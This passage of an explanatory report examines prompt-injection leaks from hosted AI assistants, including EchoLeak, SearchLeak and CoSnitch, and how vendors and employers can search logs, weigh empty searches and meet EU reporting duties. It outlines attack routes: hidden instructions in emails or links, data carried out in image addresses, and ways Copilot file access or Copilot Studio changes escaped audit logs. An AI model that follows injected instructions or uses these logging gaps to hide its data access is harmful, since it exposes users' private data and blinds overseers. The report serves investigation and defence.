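A lack of complaints is especially weak evidence that no one used these attacks. A victim of EchoLeak would have had nothing to report. The attack needed no click, and Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so users could not trace what had happened.

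### Exploitation fields in public records

Microsoft's advisories include a yes-or-no entry for whether anyone has exploited the flaw, with no space to record whether anyone looked for signs of exploitation. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability* reproduces the entries for a leak in Copilot's Business Chat that a Microsoft employee found. The status is "Not Exploited" and the likelihood of exploitation is "N/A".

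Microsoft also marked the exploit code for both this flaw and EchoLeak "unproven", which in the CVSS system means that no exploit code is available or that an exploit is theoretical. The label does not show whether attackers used the flaw. It is also odd for EchoLeak, because Aim had built a working attack and Microsoft had confirmed the report.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds its own assessment to many CVE records. The assessment includes an "Exploitation" field, whose value is "active", "poc" (proof of concept) or "none", according to CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment*. Microsoft published EchoLeak's record on June 11, 2025, and CISA's value of "none" is dated June 14. The record has changed since, most recently in November 2026, but the assessment is still dated June 14, 2025.

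CISA (2022) defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. Its guide deliberately leaves out an "unknown" option, so analysts who do not know choose the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events. The first place the guide lists to look for public reports of exploitation is the vendor's own notification. CISA's "none" for EchoLeak may therefore repeat Microsoft's statement rather than add independent evidence.

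CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, which gives the current definitions for this field, defines the answer as "none" when an analyst has searched adequately for exploit code and found nothing. The analyst searches public sources for the code and does not check the vendor's logs for victims.

"None" is debatable for EchoLeak even under this definition. "Poc" covers flaws with a well-known method of exploitation as well as those with published code. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* shows that Aim described its method publicly on the day of the advisory. CERT/CC lists types of flaw that analysts could mark "poc" because the method is well known, including command injection. Microsoft calls EchoLeak "AI command injection" in its summary but files it under the broader category of injection, which is not on the list. An analyst could defend either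 value without checking any mailboxes.

To mark a flaw "active", an analyst needs shared, observable and reliable evidence of real attacks, along with credible public reporting. With a hosted assistant, that evidence usually has to come from the vendor. An older version of the definitions used "poc" when someone attested to exploitation but kept the evidence private. The current version has no category for that case. Analysts with different sources also disagree. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploitation, gives the example of a flaw that CISA marked "POC" and VulnCheck marked "ACTIVE".

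CISA also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which federal agencies must fix by set dates. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry:

- The flaw has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that someone exploited it in the wild.
- There is a clear action for affected organisations to take, such as installing an update.

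The evidence condition is fairly broad. Failed attempts and attacks on decoy systems count, but scanning, research and proofs of concept do not. The other two conditions exclude many hosted assistants. OpenAI generally assigns no CVE numbers to server-side flaws, so a ChatGPT leak could fail the first condition even if OpenAI had proof of an attack. A server-side fix may fail the third because customers have nothing to install. CISA also describes exploitation as running malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, which poorly describes an attack where a model follows instructions in an email. A hosted assistant's absence from the catalogue is therefore almost no evidence that attackers did not target it.

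The public page for EchoLeak also includes a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. On November 16, 2026, the forecast was 7.2 percent, higher than for about 94 percent of scored vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer about 18 months earlier. The model may be useful for installed software, but customers can't use this forecast to judge their past or future risk from EchoLeak.

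### How a vendor could search its logs

A look-back search is done after a flaw is known, to check old logs for signs that someone exploited it. For most hosted assistants, only the vendor can do this thoroughly, because customers see less of what the assistant did.

The vendor first has to determine the exposure window. It opens when the vulnerable feature went live, which may be long before the finder's report, and closes when the last effective repair reached every server. Both dates can be hard to establish. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix for EchoLeak in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May, so a search that stopped at the April fix could have missed later attacks. For ShadowLeak, Radware's timeline puts the repair in early August, but Insurance Journal reports that "OpenAI told Radware it fixed the flaw on September 3", which could be the date of the repair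 or of the message. A careful search would run to September 3, since checking another month of logs takes little extra work.

Next, engineers work out which traces an attack would have left. They can start from the finder's demonstration, but a search for its exact text would mostly return the finder's own tests. A broader search for emails that addressed the assistant would have missed the EchoLeak email, which mentioned neither Copilot nor AI, according to SecurityWeek. Attacks vary less in how they send data out than in how they are worded. For SearchLeak, Varonis advised customers to look for Copilot search links that contained encoded text or page code, and for unusual requests to Bing's image service, The Next Web reports. An attacker could reword the prompt but still needed a request of this kind to receive the data.

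The vendor then queries its records of prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outbound requests, and joins them by conversation. Each event may look ordinary by itself, because assistants routinely read outsiders' emails, open private files and fetch web pages. A conversation is suspicious when an outsider's text came in, the assistant read private data unrelated to the user's question, and a request then went to an unfamiliar address with a long encoded string in it. Prompts alone are not enough to investigate an attack like Reprompt. Its later commands came from the attacker's server, so the vendor could tell from the opening prompt that an attack had begun, but not what data it took.

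Some of the matches will be researchers' tests. The finder can supply the accounts, dates and addresses it used so the vendor can exclude those matches. Other researchers may have tested the same flaw without reporting it, and their activity can look exactly like an attack. In September 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). They proved their access with a harmless change request, stopped and reported the flaws. Logs of the takeover would have shown an outsider in real employees' accounts, and only the researchers' later actions made their intent clear. A vendor should therefore treat an unexplained match as a possible attack until someone accounts for it.

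Finally, the vendor notifies the people affected. An employer needs to know which accounts were involved and on which days, and which documents or messages the assistant read. If the logs show that an attack ran but not which data it took, the vendor can still list what the assistant could have accessed.

A vendor may no longer have old logs when it searches for signs of exploitation. Microsoft took 230 to 260 days to fix CoSnitch after the report. Suppose a vendor keeps detailed logs for 90 days and starts searching on the day of a fix that took this long. Its logs would cover 35 to 39 percent of the time since the report, and none of the time before it. The vendor can avoid most of this loss by saving the relevant logs and running a first search as soon as it has reproduced the flaw.

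The most useful logs contain the conversations and mail that the vendor has promised to protect, and contracts or data-protection law may restrict who can read them and how long the vendor may keep them. Deleting logs sooner also protects users, because a thief who breaks in later finds less. With automated queries, staff need to open only the conversations that match, but there can still be many. If a vendor has logged a billion requests, 20 of them real attacks, and its query wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000, staff would have to sort through about 10,000 false matches, many of them private, to find at most 20 attacks. A narrower query would expose fewer users' conversations but miss more attacks.

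Exploitation that produces normal-looking traffic is easier for the vendor to detect than for anyone else. Varonis is right that CoSnitch's request would look like a routine page fetch on a network monitor. But Microsoft's servers made that request, so Microsoft could have examined the full address and the conversation that led to it, if it had kept both. Accidental leaks, like the one Uzonyi suspected, are harder to search for because they involve no attacker's server.

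### How much an empty search proves

A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of exploitation, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that someone exploited the flaw. Let *d* be the chance that the search would detect exploitation if it had happened. An empty result can arise in two ways. Either someone exploited the flaw and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or nobody exploited it, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance of exploitation after an empty search is

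*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

The inputs in this table are assumed, because nobody has published a measured value of either one for an AI assistant.

| Assumed chance of exploitation before the search | No search (*d* = 0) | Weak search (*d* = 20%) | Strong search (*d* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 4.1% |

A weak search barely changes the estimate, while a strong one cuts it by a factor of seven to ten. When a finder who can't see the vendor's logs reports no evidence of exploitation, the estimate should stay close to the one in the "no search" column, even if the finder is sincere. The formula also assumes that staff have correctly dismissed any false matches.

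The final percentage depends on *p*, which is a guess, but the effect of the search on the odds does not. A search that finds nothing multiplies the earlier odds of exploitation by 1 − *d*. People who disagree about *p* can therefore still agree that such a search cuts the odds to a tenth if *d* is 90 percent, but by only a fifth if *d* is 20 percent. A vendor that wants people to believe its statement should publish whatever helps them judge *d*, such as the dates its logs covered and the kinds of record it searched.

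Missing logs limit how high *d* can be. If the surviving logs cover 37 percent of the exposure window, attacks were equally likely throughout it, and the search catches 80 percent of the attacks in those logs, then *d* is about 30 percent. If the search finds nothing, a starting estimate of 5 percent for the chance of exploitation falls only to 3.6 percent. A vendor could estimate the 80 percent figure by running varied versions of the attack from test accounts and counting how many the search finds, though real attackers may use versions its engineers did not think of.

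The size of the attack also matters. Suppose the search has a 5 percent chance of spotting any one theft, independently of the others. It would then have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 thefts. If the starting estimate for each scenario were 5 percent, finding nothing would reduce the chance of a 50-victim campaign to 0.4 percent, but the chance of a single theft only to 4.8 percent. "No evidence of exploitation" can therefore be good evidence against a mass campaign but poor evidence against the theft of one executive's mail. A flaw like EchoLeak suits targeted theft because an attacker could aim it at a chosen person with one email.

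### Reporting duties that begin with knowledge

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves, though with no strict deadline (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Breaches of the act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

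It is unclear how far the duty applies to hosted assistants. The act covers products that users obtain and run themselves, such as a phone app, a browser extension or a coding assistant. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside it, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a web application used only through a browser is not covered unless it supports the functions of a covered product. But the act does cover remote processing that a product needs to work. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives the example of a mobile app that depends on its manufacturer's own database or programming interface.

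ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all have phone apps that depend on their vendors' servers. On a plain reading, those servers are in scope to the extent that the apps need them. Vendors would then have to report a leak in a server feature that the apps use, such as reading a connected mailbox, if attackers exploited it. A flaw confined to the browser version, as Parameter's shared-link attack on ChatGPT may have been, could fall outside the scope, even though victims would lose the same data. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Larger cloud providers have separate incident-reporting duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive.

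Even for a covered product, a report of a serious flaw does not start the 24-hour clock. EU rules reproduced by Springlex (2026) define an actively exploited vulnerability as one with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it". The regulation exempts flaws found through good-faith research. According to Jones Day's summary of the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw. If Microsoft had learned of EchoLeak this autumn with no sign of an attack, this rule would not have required it to report the flaw.

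Data-protection law has a similar trigger but covers more kinds of leak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation responsible for personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. A breach does not require an attacker, so if ChatGPT really did show Uzonyi a stranger's medical records, that was an unauthorised disclosure. With a workplace assistant, the employer is normally the organisation responsible, and the vendor must inform the employer of any breach it learns of. Without that notice, the employer may never learn that it has something to report.

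Both laws therefore impose duties based on what a company knows, which gives it a reason not to investigate. An industry group, SAFECode, begins its decision tree for the Cyber Resilience Act by asking whether the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited its product. A vendor that has never searched can honestly answer no. If there is a 5 percent chance that the flaw was exploited, as assumed, and a thorough search would detect exploitation 90 percent of the time, then searching has a 4.5 percent chance of turning up something the vendor must report. Without a search, the chance of learning of something reportable is close to zero unless a victim or outside investigator comes forward.

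The incentive also applies to old flaws. Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they already knew about before September 11, 2026, but Addleshaw Goddard points out that they do have to report exploitation they learn of afterwards, even if they knew of the flaw before then. Microsoft could therefore take on a reporting duty it wouldn't otherwise have by searching its 2025 logs today. If it found that someone had used EchoLeak, it might have 24 hours to report it, assuming that the affected part of Copilot is in scope.

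A vendor can rely on ignorance only to a limited extent. Orrick reports that the Commission wants "becoming aware" read in line with the GDPR's guidelines on breach notification, which expect organisations to have measures for detecting breaches and to investigate possible ones promptly. A vendor that received a working demonstration of data theft and declined to check its logs would struggle to argue that it had made a proper assessment. Checking may also carry less risk than vendors fear, because regulators usually keep the reports confidential, according to Werry and colleagues. If a manufacturer fails to tell its users in good time, the national response team can tell them, but only if it knows there was an attack.

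Regulators will have trouble telling a vendor that searched and found nothing from one that never searched. Werry and colleagues' list of fields on the EU reporting form includes the nature of the exploit and, if known, the attacker, but not how the manufacturer looked for victims. The form also doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide to the act. A vendor that finds no exploitation files no form. On balance, the rules are better at punishing a company that hides a known attack than one that avoids learning of it. Requiring a look-back search after every serious leak would remove most of the advantage of not looking, but vendors would have to keep more private logs and let their staff read more of them.

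## What audit logs show of the data an assistant read

An employer that learns of a leak in its workplace assistant can do some of the investigating itself using audit logs, which record who accessed which data and when. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer these logs to business customers. The logs usually identify the employee's account and often the files, but they rarely show where the data went next. Until August 2025, Microsoft's log could omit a file that Copilot had read if the user asked Copilot to summarize the file without linking to it.

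### What an investigator has to reconstruct

Suppose an outsider's email has told a workplace assistant to find salary data and send it out. An investigator first needs to know whose request triggered the attack, and when. The investigator then needs the hostile text, because without it an unusual search may simply have come from an employee's own question. The investigator also needs a list of the private files and messages the assistant opened, and a record of what it sent and to which address.

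An assistant may read a salary file without leaking it, because a filter blocks the outgoing link or the user never clicks it. The list of opened files is therefore roughly the most an attacker could have taken through that request, and only a record of outgoing traffic can confirm that any data left.

These records also need a common identifier, because a busy employee may have several requests running at once.

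### Microsoft's Copilot record, field by field

Microsoft 365 writes a record called CopilotInteraction when a user exchanges messages with Copilot. Customers with auditing turned on get these records automatically and at no extra charge, according to Microsoft. The main fields are:

| Field | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| User, time and IP address | The account that made the request, and from where | Whether the person wrote the prompt or a link supplied it |
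| AppHost | The program in which the user opened Copilot, such as Word or Teams | |
| Contexts | The file, chat or meeting the user had open | |
| ThreadId | An identifier for the conversation | |
| Messages | An identifier for each prompt and response, and a flag for jailbreak attempts | The words |
| AccessedResources | The name, location, type and sensitivity label of each item, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it | The passages Copilot used |
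| XPIADetected | A flag on each item in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection | Injections that Microsoft missed |
| AISystemPlugin | Plug-ins, including a marker for web searches through Bing | The search terms and the pages |

An investigator would probably check the XPIADetected field first. A value of "true" identifies the hostile document, but "false" is easy to misread because it means only that the detector found nothing. The EchoLeak email, for example, got past Copilot's classifier for hostile instructions. A search for flagged items will therefore find the attacks that Microsoft recognised but miss the ones most likely to have succeeded.

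Two sample records in Microsoft's *Copilot 交互事件概述*, a Chinese-language overview of these events, show that the log needs interpretation. In the first, from December 2023, a user works with Copilot in Word on a document about elephants. The document is listed under Contexts, but AccessedResources is empty, so an investigator who searched only AccessedResources would miss the file the user had open. The second record lists a company document that Copilot read and the marker for a Bing search. Copilot used both while answering one request, but the record does not show whether the search included any of the document's text.

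Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log includes the text of conversations. Microsoft writes in one place that the log captures prompts and responses. But *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as davidrobbins (2026), states that the log records that an interaction took place but leaves out the text. The list of fields supports the second account, since the Messages field contains identifiers and flags but no text.

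The text of prompts and responses is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Users and ordinary administrators cannot open the folder, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases. Staff with a special viewing role can also read the text in a separate activity viewer. A keyword search returns only the messages that match, so searching for a phrase from a hostile prompt may return the prompt without Copilot's answer. An optional setting adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match.

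Other evidence is easier to lose. Copilot stores its memories of a user separately, as hidden contact entries, and davidrobbins warns that legal holds and retention policies do not cover them. If an attacker planted an instruction in a memory and the user deleted that memory, the employer might still have the conversation but not the instruction. The audit record identifies a file but does not preserve its contents, so a salary sheet edited in March no longer shows what Copilot read in January. Employers can set a policy that keeps the exact version of each file Copilot refers to, but they have to do so before the attack.

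### How long the records last

Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default. For users with its top-tier licence, it keeps records from its mail, file-storage and sign-in services for a year, but this longer default does not cover Copilot. A custom policy can keep Copilot records for up to ten years if the user has the necessary licences.

Extending the retention period affects only new audit records, because Microsoft sets each record's expiry date when the record enters the log. An employer that extends the period after reading about a flaw will still lose its existing records on schedule unless it exports them first. A legal hold on the mailbox, however, stops Microsoft from permanently deleting the conversation text.

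When Aim Security published EchoLeak on June 11, 2025, a customer with default settings could search audit logs back to December 13, 2024. Those logs covered the period since Aim's report in January, but not most of 2024, when Copilot may already have been vulnerable. With each day the customer waited, it lost the oldest day of logs.

Users can also delete a conversation, which may shorten the time its text is kept. If a retention policy applies, the stored copy remains searchable until the retention period ends. In an example from Microsoft, a user deletes a prompt after 10 days under a 30-day policy, and compliance staff can still find it for the remaining 20 days. If an employer has not set such a policy, the text may no longer be available.

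### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic provide

Google splits the evidence among several logs. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, the Gemini log records the action, the application, a broad category and the part of the interface where the user started. A record may therefore show that an employee summarised a Drive file with Gemini, but not which file. *Gemini for Workspace log events* also lists details of the user's network and device. Neither page lists a field for the prompt. The Gemini log began on June 20, 2025 and goes back at most 180 days.

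The missing file names are in the logs of the services that store the data. Since 2024, Drive has recorded an "item content accessed" event for each file that Gemini opens to answer a query, according to Google (2024). Google added a similar event to Gmail in autumn 2025. *Updates to Gmail log events* (Google, 2025) explains that the event lists Gemini as the application that read the message, so investigators can distinguish Gemini's access from the employee's. Google (2026) extended audit logging to Gemini Notebook in September. The published fields of the Gemini log do not include a conversation identifier, so investigators have to match its entries to the Drive and Gmail events by account and time, which becomes guesswork when one user makes several requests within a minute.

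OpenAI provides logs to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers through its Compliance Platform. It introduced downloadable log files in December 2025, covering administrator actions, sign-ins and use of Codex, and added a new conversation log in March 2026. *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, from Fivetran, a company that copies data between business systems, also lists logs for connected apps, app authorisations and custom agents. Since there is a log for connected apps, customers can probably see when ChatGPT used a connected mailbox. It is unclear whether they can see each message it read, because OpenAI shows the detailed documentation only to logged-in customers.

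The main weakness of these logs is that OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days. It advises customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. Check Point published its bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on November 5, 2026, 48 days after OpenAI's fix. A customer that had not been downloading the logs and first looked that day would have found records going back only to October 6, all from after the fix.

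Anthropic offers Claude Enterprise customers two sources of records, and the easier one to use contains much less. An owner can export an audit log of the past 180 days, which lists sign-ins, file uploads and the creation or deletion of conversations. The export omits the text of chats, and none of the listed events covers Claude reading data through a connected service. The second source is a programming interface for compliance staff, which Anthropic enables on request. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, it returns the text of each message, the files the user uploaded, and the files and documents Claude produced. The page lists no separate entry for material Claude fetched from a connected mailbox, so if Claude read 20 emails and quoted one, the chat record might contain only that one.

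Records of Claude's agents are probably more useful. Anthropic's *Compliance API* includes session transcripts from Claude Code, the office agent Cowork and the Chrome extension, if users are signed in with their Enterprise account. Customers can also stream events from Cowork and Claude Code to their own systems to keep a copy that Anthropic's retention settings don't affect. But businesses that build products on Anthropic's developer platform can see administrative events but not prompts and responses, according to Anthropic, so they have to log conversations themselves.

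| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Workspace | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | In the user's mailbox | Not in the Gemini log | Conversation log | Compliance interface |
| Company files and mail the assistant read | Listed in the Copilot record | Drive and Gmail logs | App log, details not public | Uploaded files, and no listed event for connected services |
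| Where data went | Marker for web searches only | No listed field | Details not public | No listed field for chats |
| Default history | 180 days | 180 days for the Gemini log | 30 days | 180 days for the audit export, and the customer's own retention setting for chats |

For files and mail, Microsoft's log is the most convenient because one record connects the user, the conversation and the items. However, its list of files depended on what the assistant put in its answer. Google's logging avoids this problem if Drive itself creates an event whenever Gemini opens a file.

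### The Copilot logging flaw

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was building a feature that relied on Copilot's audit records when he noticed by chance that some of them were wrong. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally listed the file. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still read and summarised it, but the log did not show the access.

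Korman calls the resulting log "empty", which could mean that Microsoft recorded nothing. Two other accounts describe a narrower fault. heise's *AI assistant* reports an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an audit event that lacked the name of the file. If the fault was that narrow, the log still showed when the employee had used Copilot, and an investigator could start from that.

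The flaw could have let an employee about to join a competitor use Copilot to summarise confidential files without leaving the usual record in the audit log. Korman found that this worked on any file, including ones the user had not opened through Copilot before. People also triggered the flaw by accident when they asked for a plain summary, so an organisation's log could have gaps even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

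Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. On July 7 its status changed to "reproducing". When he went back on July 10 to add evidence, Copilot was already behaving differently, although in Microsoft's guide a flaw is fixed only after it has been reproduced. He asked what was happening, and Microsoft changed the status to "develop" without explaining. On August 2 it told him that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish on August 18.

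Korman then asked for a CVE number. Microsoft refused, saying that it assigns numbers when customers have to act and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. He pointed out that Microsoft had promised in 2024 to assign numbers to some cloud flaws even when customers didn't have to act. Microsoft replied that the promise covered critical vulnerabilities and that it had rated this one "important", a rating he had not heard of until then. On August 14, Microsoft told him in a call that it had no plans to inform customers either.

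Microsoft fixed the problem 44 days after Korman reported it, faster than any of the three Copilot fixes with known dates among the published leaks. But it could have started much earlier, because Michael Bargury, co-founder and technology chief of the security company Zenity, had shown the problem in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Korman learned of the talk only after making his own report. Anyone who saw the talk, live or later, had a year to use the technique.

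Korman accepts that the second reason for refusing a CVE number was consistent with Microsoft's policy. He objects that the policy depends on the severity rating, when under the CVE rules it also matters whether anyone outside the vendor needs to assess a risk. His case is strong on this point, because only the customer knows whether it relied on the log in a dismissal, a lawsuit or a compliance report. Some US health-care organisations, for example, use such logs to comply with HIPAA, the medical privacy law. Microsoft could not assess these risks for its customers, and a notice after August 17 would not have helped an attacker, because the technique no longer worked.

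The logging flaw also affects what customers could learn about EchoLeak, because it was still open when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025. A customer that searched its Copilot logs that June for unexpected file access could have missed files because the logs omitted them. It is unclear whether an EchoLeak attack would have triggered the logging flaw, since that would depend on whether Copilot's answer linked to what it had read. But the search was less likely to detect an attack than the customer had reason to believe.

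### What a later fix can recover

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record now included the files Copilot had reviewed, and the copy of the conversation in the mailbox now also listed them. This was one request by one tester, so it confirms that Microsoft fixed the simplest version of the problem, but other ways of getting Copilot to read a file might still leave it out of the audit record.

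Nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft added the missing file names to old records. A customer can infer some of them by searching for Copilot interactions before August 18, 2025 that list no files, then reading the stored answers in the users' mailboxes. An answer that quotes a project name or an unusual figure may identify the document, but a more general one may fit dozens of files. If the conversation was deleted, there may be no answer to check.

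The storage service's logs are unlikely to fill the gap. Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft records a Copilot interaction but does not record that the user opened the file in SharePoint, where many companies keep documents. He thinks this is sensible, because the user did not open the file directly. But it means there was no second, independent entry to compare with the faulty one.

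Even this partial reconstruction needs records from before the full fix, and under the default settings the last of those expired around February 13, 2026. A notice in August 2025 would have given every customer about six months to export them. Customers that learned of the problem later or never lost that chance, unless they already had a longer retention policy.

A second gap appeared within days of the fix, in Copilot Studio, the tool companies use to build their own assistants. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring software company Datadog, reports that in tests on August 29, 2025, Microsoft's audit log did not record four kinds of administrative change: removing an assistant's sign-in requirement, turning off its detailed logging, sharing it with other users and publishing the new version.

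The changes could also have hidden later theft. Microsoft creates a CopilotInteraction record only for a signed-in user, so anonymous visitors to an exposed assistant leave none. An insider who made these changes could then have used the assistant from outside the company to take data, and the log would have recorded neither the change nor the conversation.

Microsoft again rated the problem important, and by October all four events were appearing. In November, Datadog found that two of them were missing again. Datadog last sent test data on January 27, 2026, and on March 2 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog suggests that customers check related records from the affected weeks, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio and the creation of assistants. These can narrow down who was using the tool, but not what that person changed.

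Both research teams found the gaps by performing actions and checking whether the log recorded them. Any customer can do the same by having an administrator ask the assistant to read a harmless file in several ways, wait a day for delayed entries, and compare the log with a list of what happened. The test is worth repeating after product updates, because Datadog's events disappeared again after a successful retest.

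### Why a complete log can still look normal

An assistant works with its user's permissions, so the log attributes the attacker's search to the employee. In older kinds of theft, an intruder may sign in from an unusual country or try folders that the account cannot open. With prompt injection, the employee signs in from their usual location, and the assistant opens only files that the employee could open. The remaining clue is a mismatch between the request and the files, such as when the employee asks for a meeting summary and the assistant opens payroll data. Software cannot check for that without the text of the prompt, which most of the main audit records leave out.

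Assistants also open far more documents than they use. Suppose Copilot reads 20 documents to answer a question and quotes two. An investigator could conclude from the audit record that up to 20 documents were exposed. The answer shows text from only two, but that count may be too low, because an attack can hide further text in a link or image address that the user never notices. An employer deciding whom to notify would be safer using the list of all 20, though this would alarm people whose data probably never leaked.

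Longer lists also create legal risks. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that if records show Copilot consulted certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. A company may therefore have reason to prefer a less detailed log, even though more detail would help it after a breach.

The customer's own network monitoring covers only some of the routes by which stolen data can leave. If a user's browser fetches an image that carries stolen data, the request crosses the customer's network, where a security gateway may record it. In CoSnitch, however, Microsoft's servers made the request, so the customer's monitoring would have provided no evidence of it.

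CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. When an employee connects a private Copilot or ChatGPT account to work material, the employer normally has no audit log, because the account belongs to the employee. Microsoft's compliance tools can partly fill this gap by recording the use of outside assistants, including the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, for a charge based on the number of records. Some of this logging works by monitoring the company's network and browsers, and customers need a separate policy to capture the text. Such monitoring can show what an employee pasted into ChatGPT at work, but not what the assistant later read from a connected account on the vendor's servers, or what the employee did on a phone at home.

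### Tracing a one-click leak

Reconstructing an imaginary attack shows how these records fit together. The attack follows the pattern of SearchLeak, and the customer has Microsoft's default settings. On January 12, 2026, an employee clicks a genuine Microsoft link that contains an attacker's prompt. Copilot searches the employee's mail and puts what it finds into the address of an image. The browser requests the image through Bing, and Bing's servers pass the request to the attacker. The customer learns of the flaw when Varonis publishes it on June 15.

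| Step | Where evidence might be | What the employer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends the link | Company mail | Seen if it came by company mail, invisible if it came by private message |
| The employee clicks | Browser history or web gateway | Seen if the company keeps full addresses, otherwise inferable |
| Copilot runs the prompt | CopilotInteraction record | Seen, with account, time and IP address |
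| The prompt's wording | Hidden mailbox folder | Seen if Microsoft stored it |
| Copilot opens mail and files | AccessedResources | Seen, as a list of items |
| Copilot puts data into an image address | Stored answer | Seen if the stored copy kept the address, otherwise inferable |
| The browser contacts Bing | Web gateway | Contact seen, contents usually invisible |
| Bing contacts the attacker | Microsoft's server logs | Invisible |
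| The attacker reads the data | Attacker's server | Invisible |

By June 15, the Copilot record is 154 days old and will be kept for 26 more days. The investigator exports all Copilot records before filtering them. Microsoft lists a specific AppHost value for AI answers in its search feature, so filtering by that value should leave fewer records to examine. The investigator can then search the stored prompts for encoded text or page code, which Varonis recommended looking for in links, and might find the January request.

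Two of the "seen" entries are uncertain. Microsoft writes that the mailbox copy includes prompts that users type and ready-made prompts that they select. A prompt that arrives in a link is neither, although Copilot may well store it the same way. Microsoft also stores the links in an answer, but in SearchLeak, Copilot turned dangerous page code into harmless text only after the browser had requested the image. The stored copy could contain the original address, the harmless version or neither.

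The contact with Bing is weak evidence because employees' browsers contact Bing all day. The connection is encrypted, so a gateway normally records only the name of the site. Some companies decrypt employees' web traffic to inspect it, and they could recover the full address and possibly the stolen text within it.

If the records survive, the employer can say with fair confidence that at a certain minute this account ran a prompt the employee did not write, and that Copilot opened these messages. It can probably add that the answer was built to send some of them out. It cannot confirm that the attacker received anything without asking Microsoft whether Bing contacted an outside address at that minute. Microsoft could answer that question faster than a request to search everything, and its staff would have to look at far less of other people's data.

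CoSnitch's method of sending data out would remove the two browser-related clues after the click. If the attack had used a consumer account instead, the employer would also lose the Copilot record and the mailbox copy. It might still have the original email and a record of a visit to a Microsoft web page, but both could result from either a theft or an ordinary click.

### Logs that customers can check for themselves

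In all these systems, the company whose product leaked also writes the log, so customers have to trust that nobody has altered or deleted an entry. A tamper-evident log reduces the need for that trust by letting customers detect such changes.

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a working example, in beta, that records each time Anthropic's staff view a customer's prompts or responses, rather than what an assistant reads. Every entry gets a numbered place in a signed log that Anthropic can only add to. Customers can check on their own computers that an entry is in the log, and that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. The second check would fail if Anthropic removed an entry that the customer had already verified.

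Such logs usually rely on a hash tree. Software reduces each record to a short fingerprint, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one remains, which the vendor signs. Changing any record changes the final fingerprint. To check one record, the customer needs only the fingerprints along its path up the tree, about log₂ *n* of them for *n* records. For a million records that is 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

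Anthropic's version covers only its developer interface and the Claude Code sessions that use it. It leaves out the Claude apps that Enterprise employees use and all automated processing. Entries name the department but not the person, and can take two business days to appear. A customer could learn from them whether a reviewer at Anthropic read a conversation, but not which emails Claude read during one.

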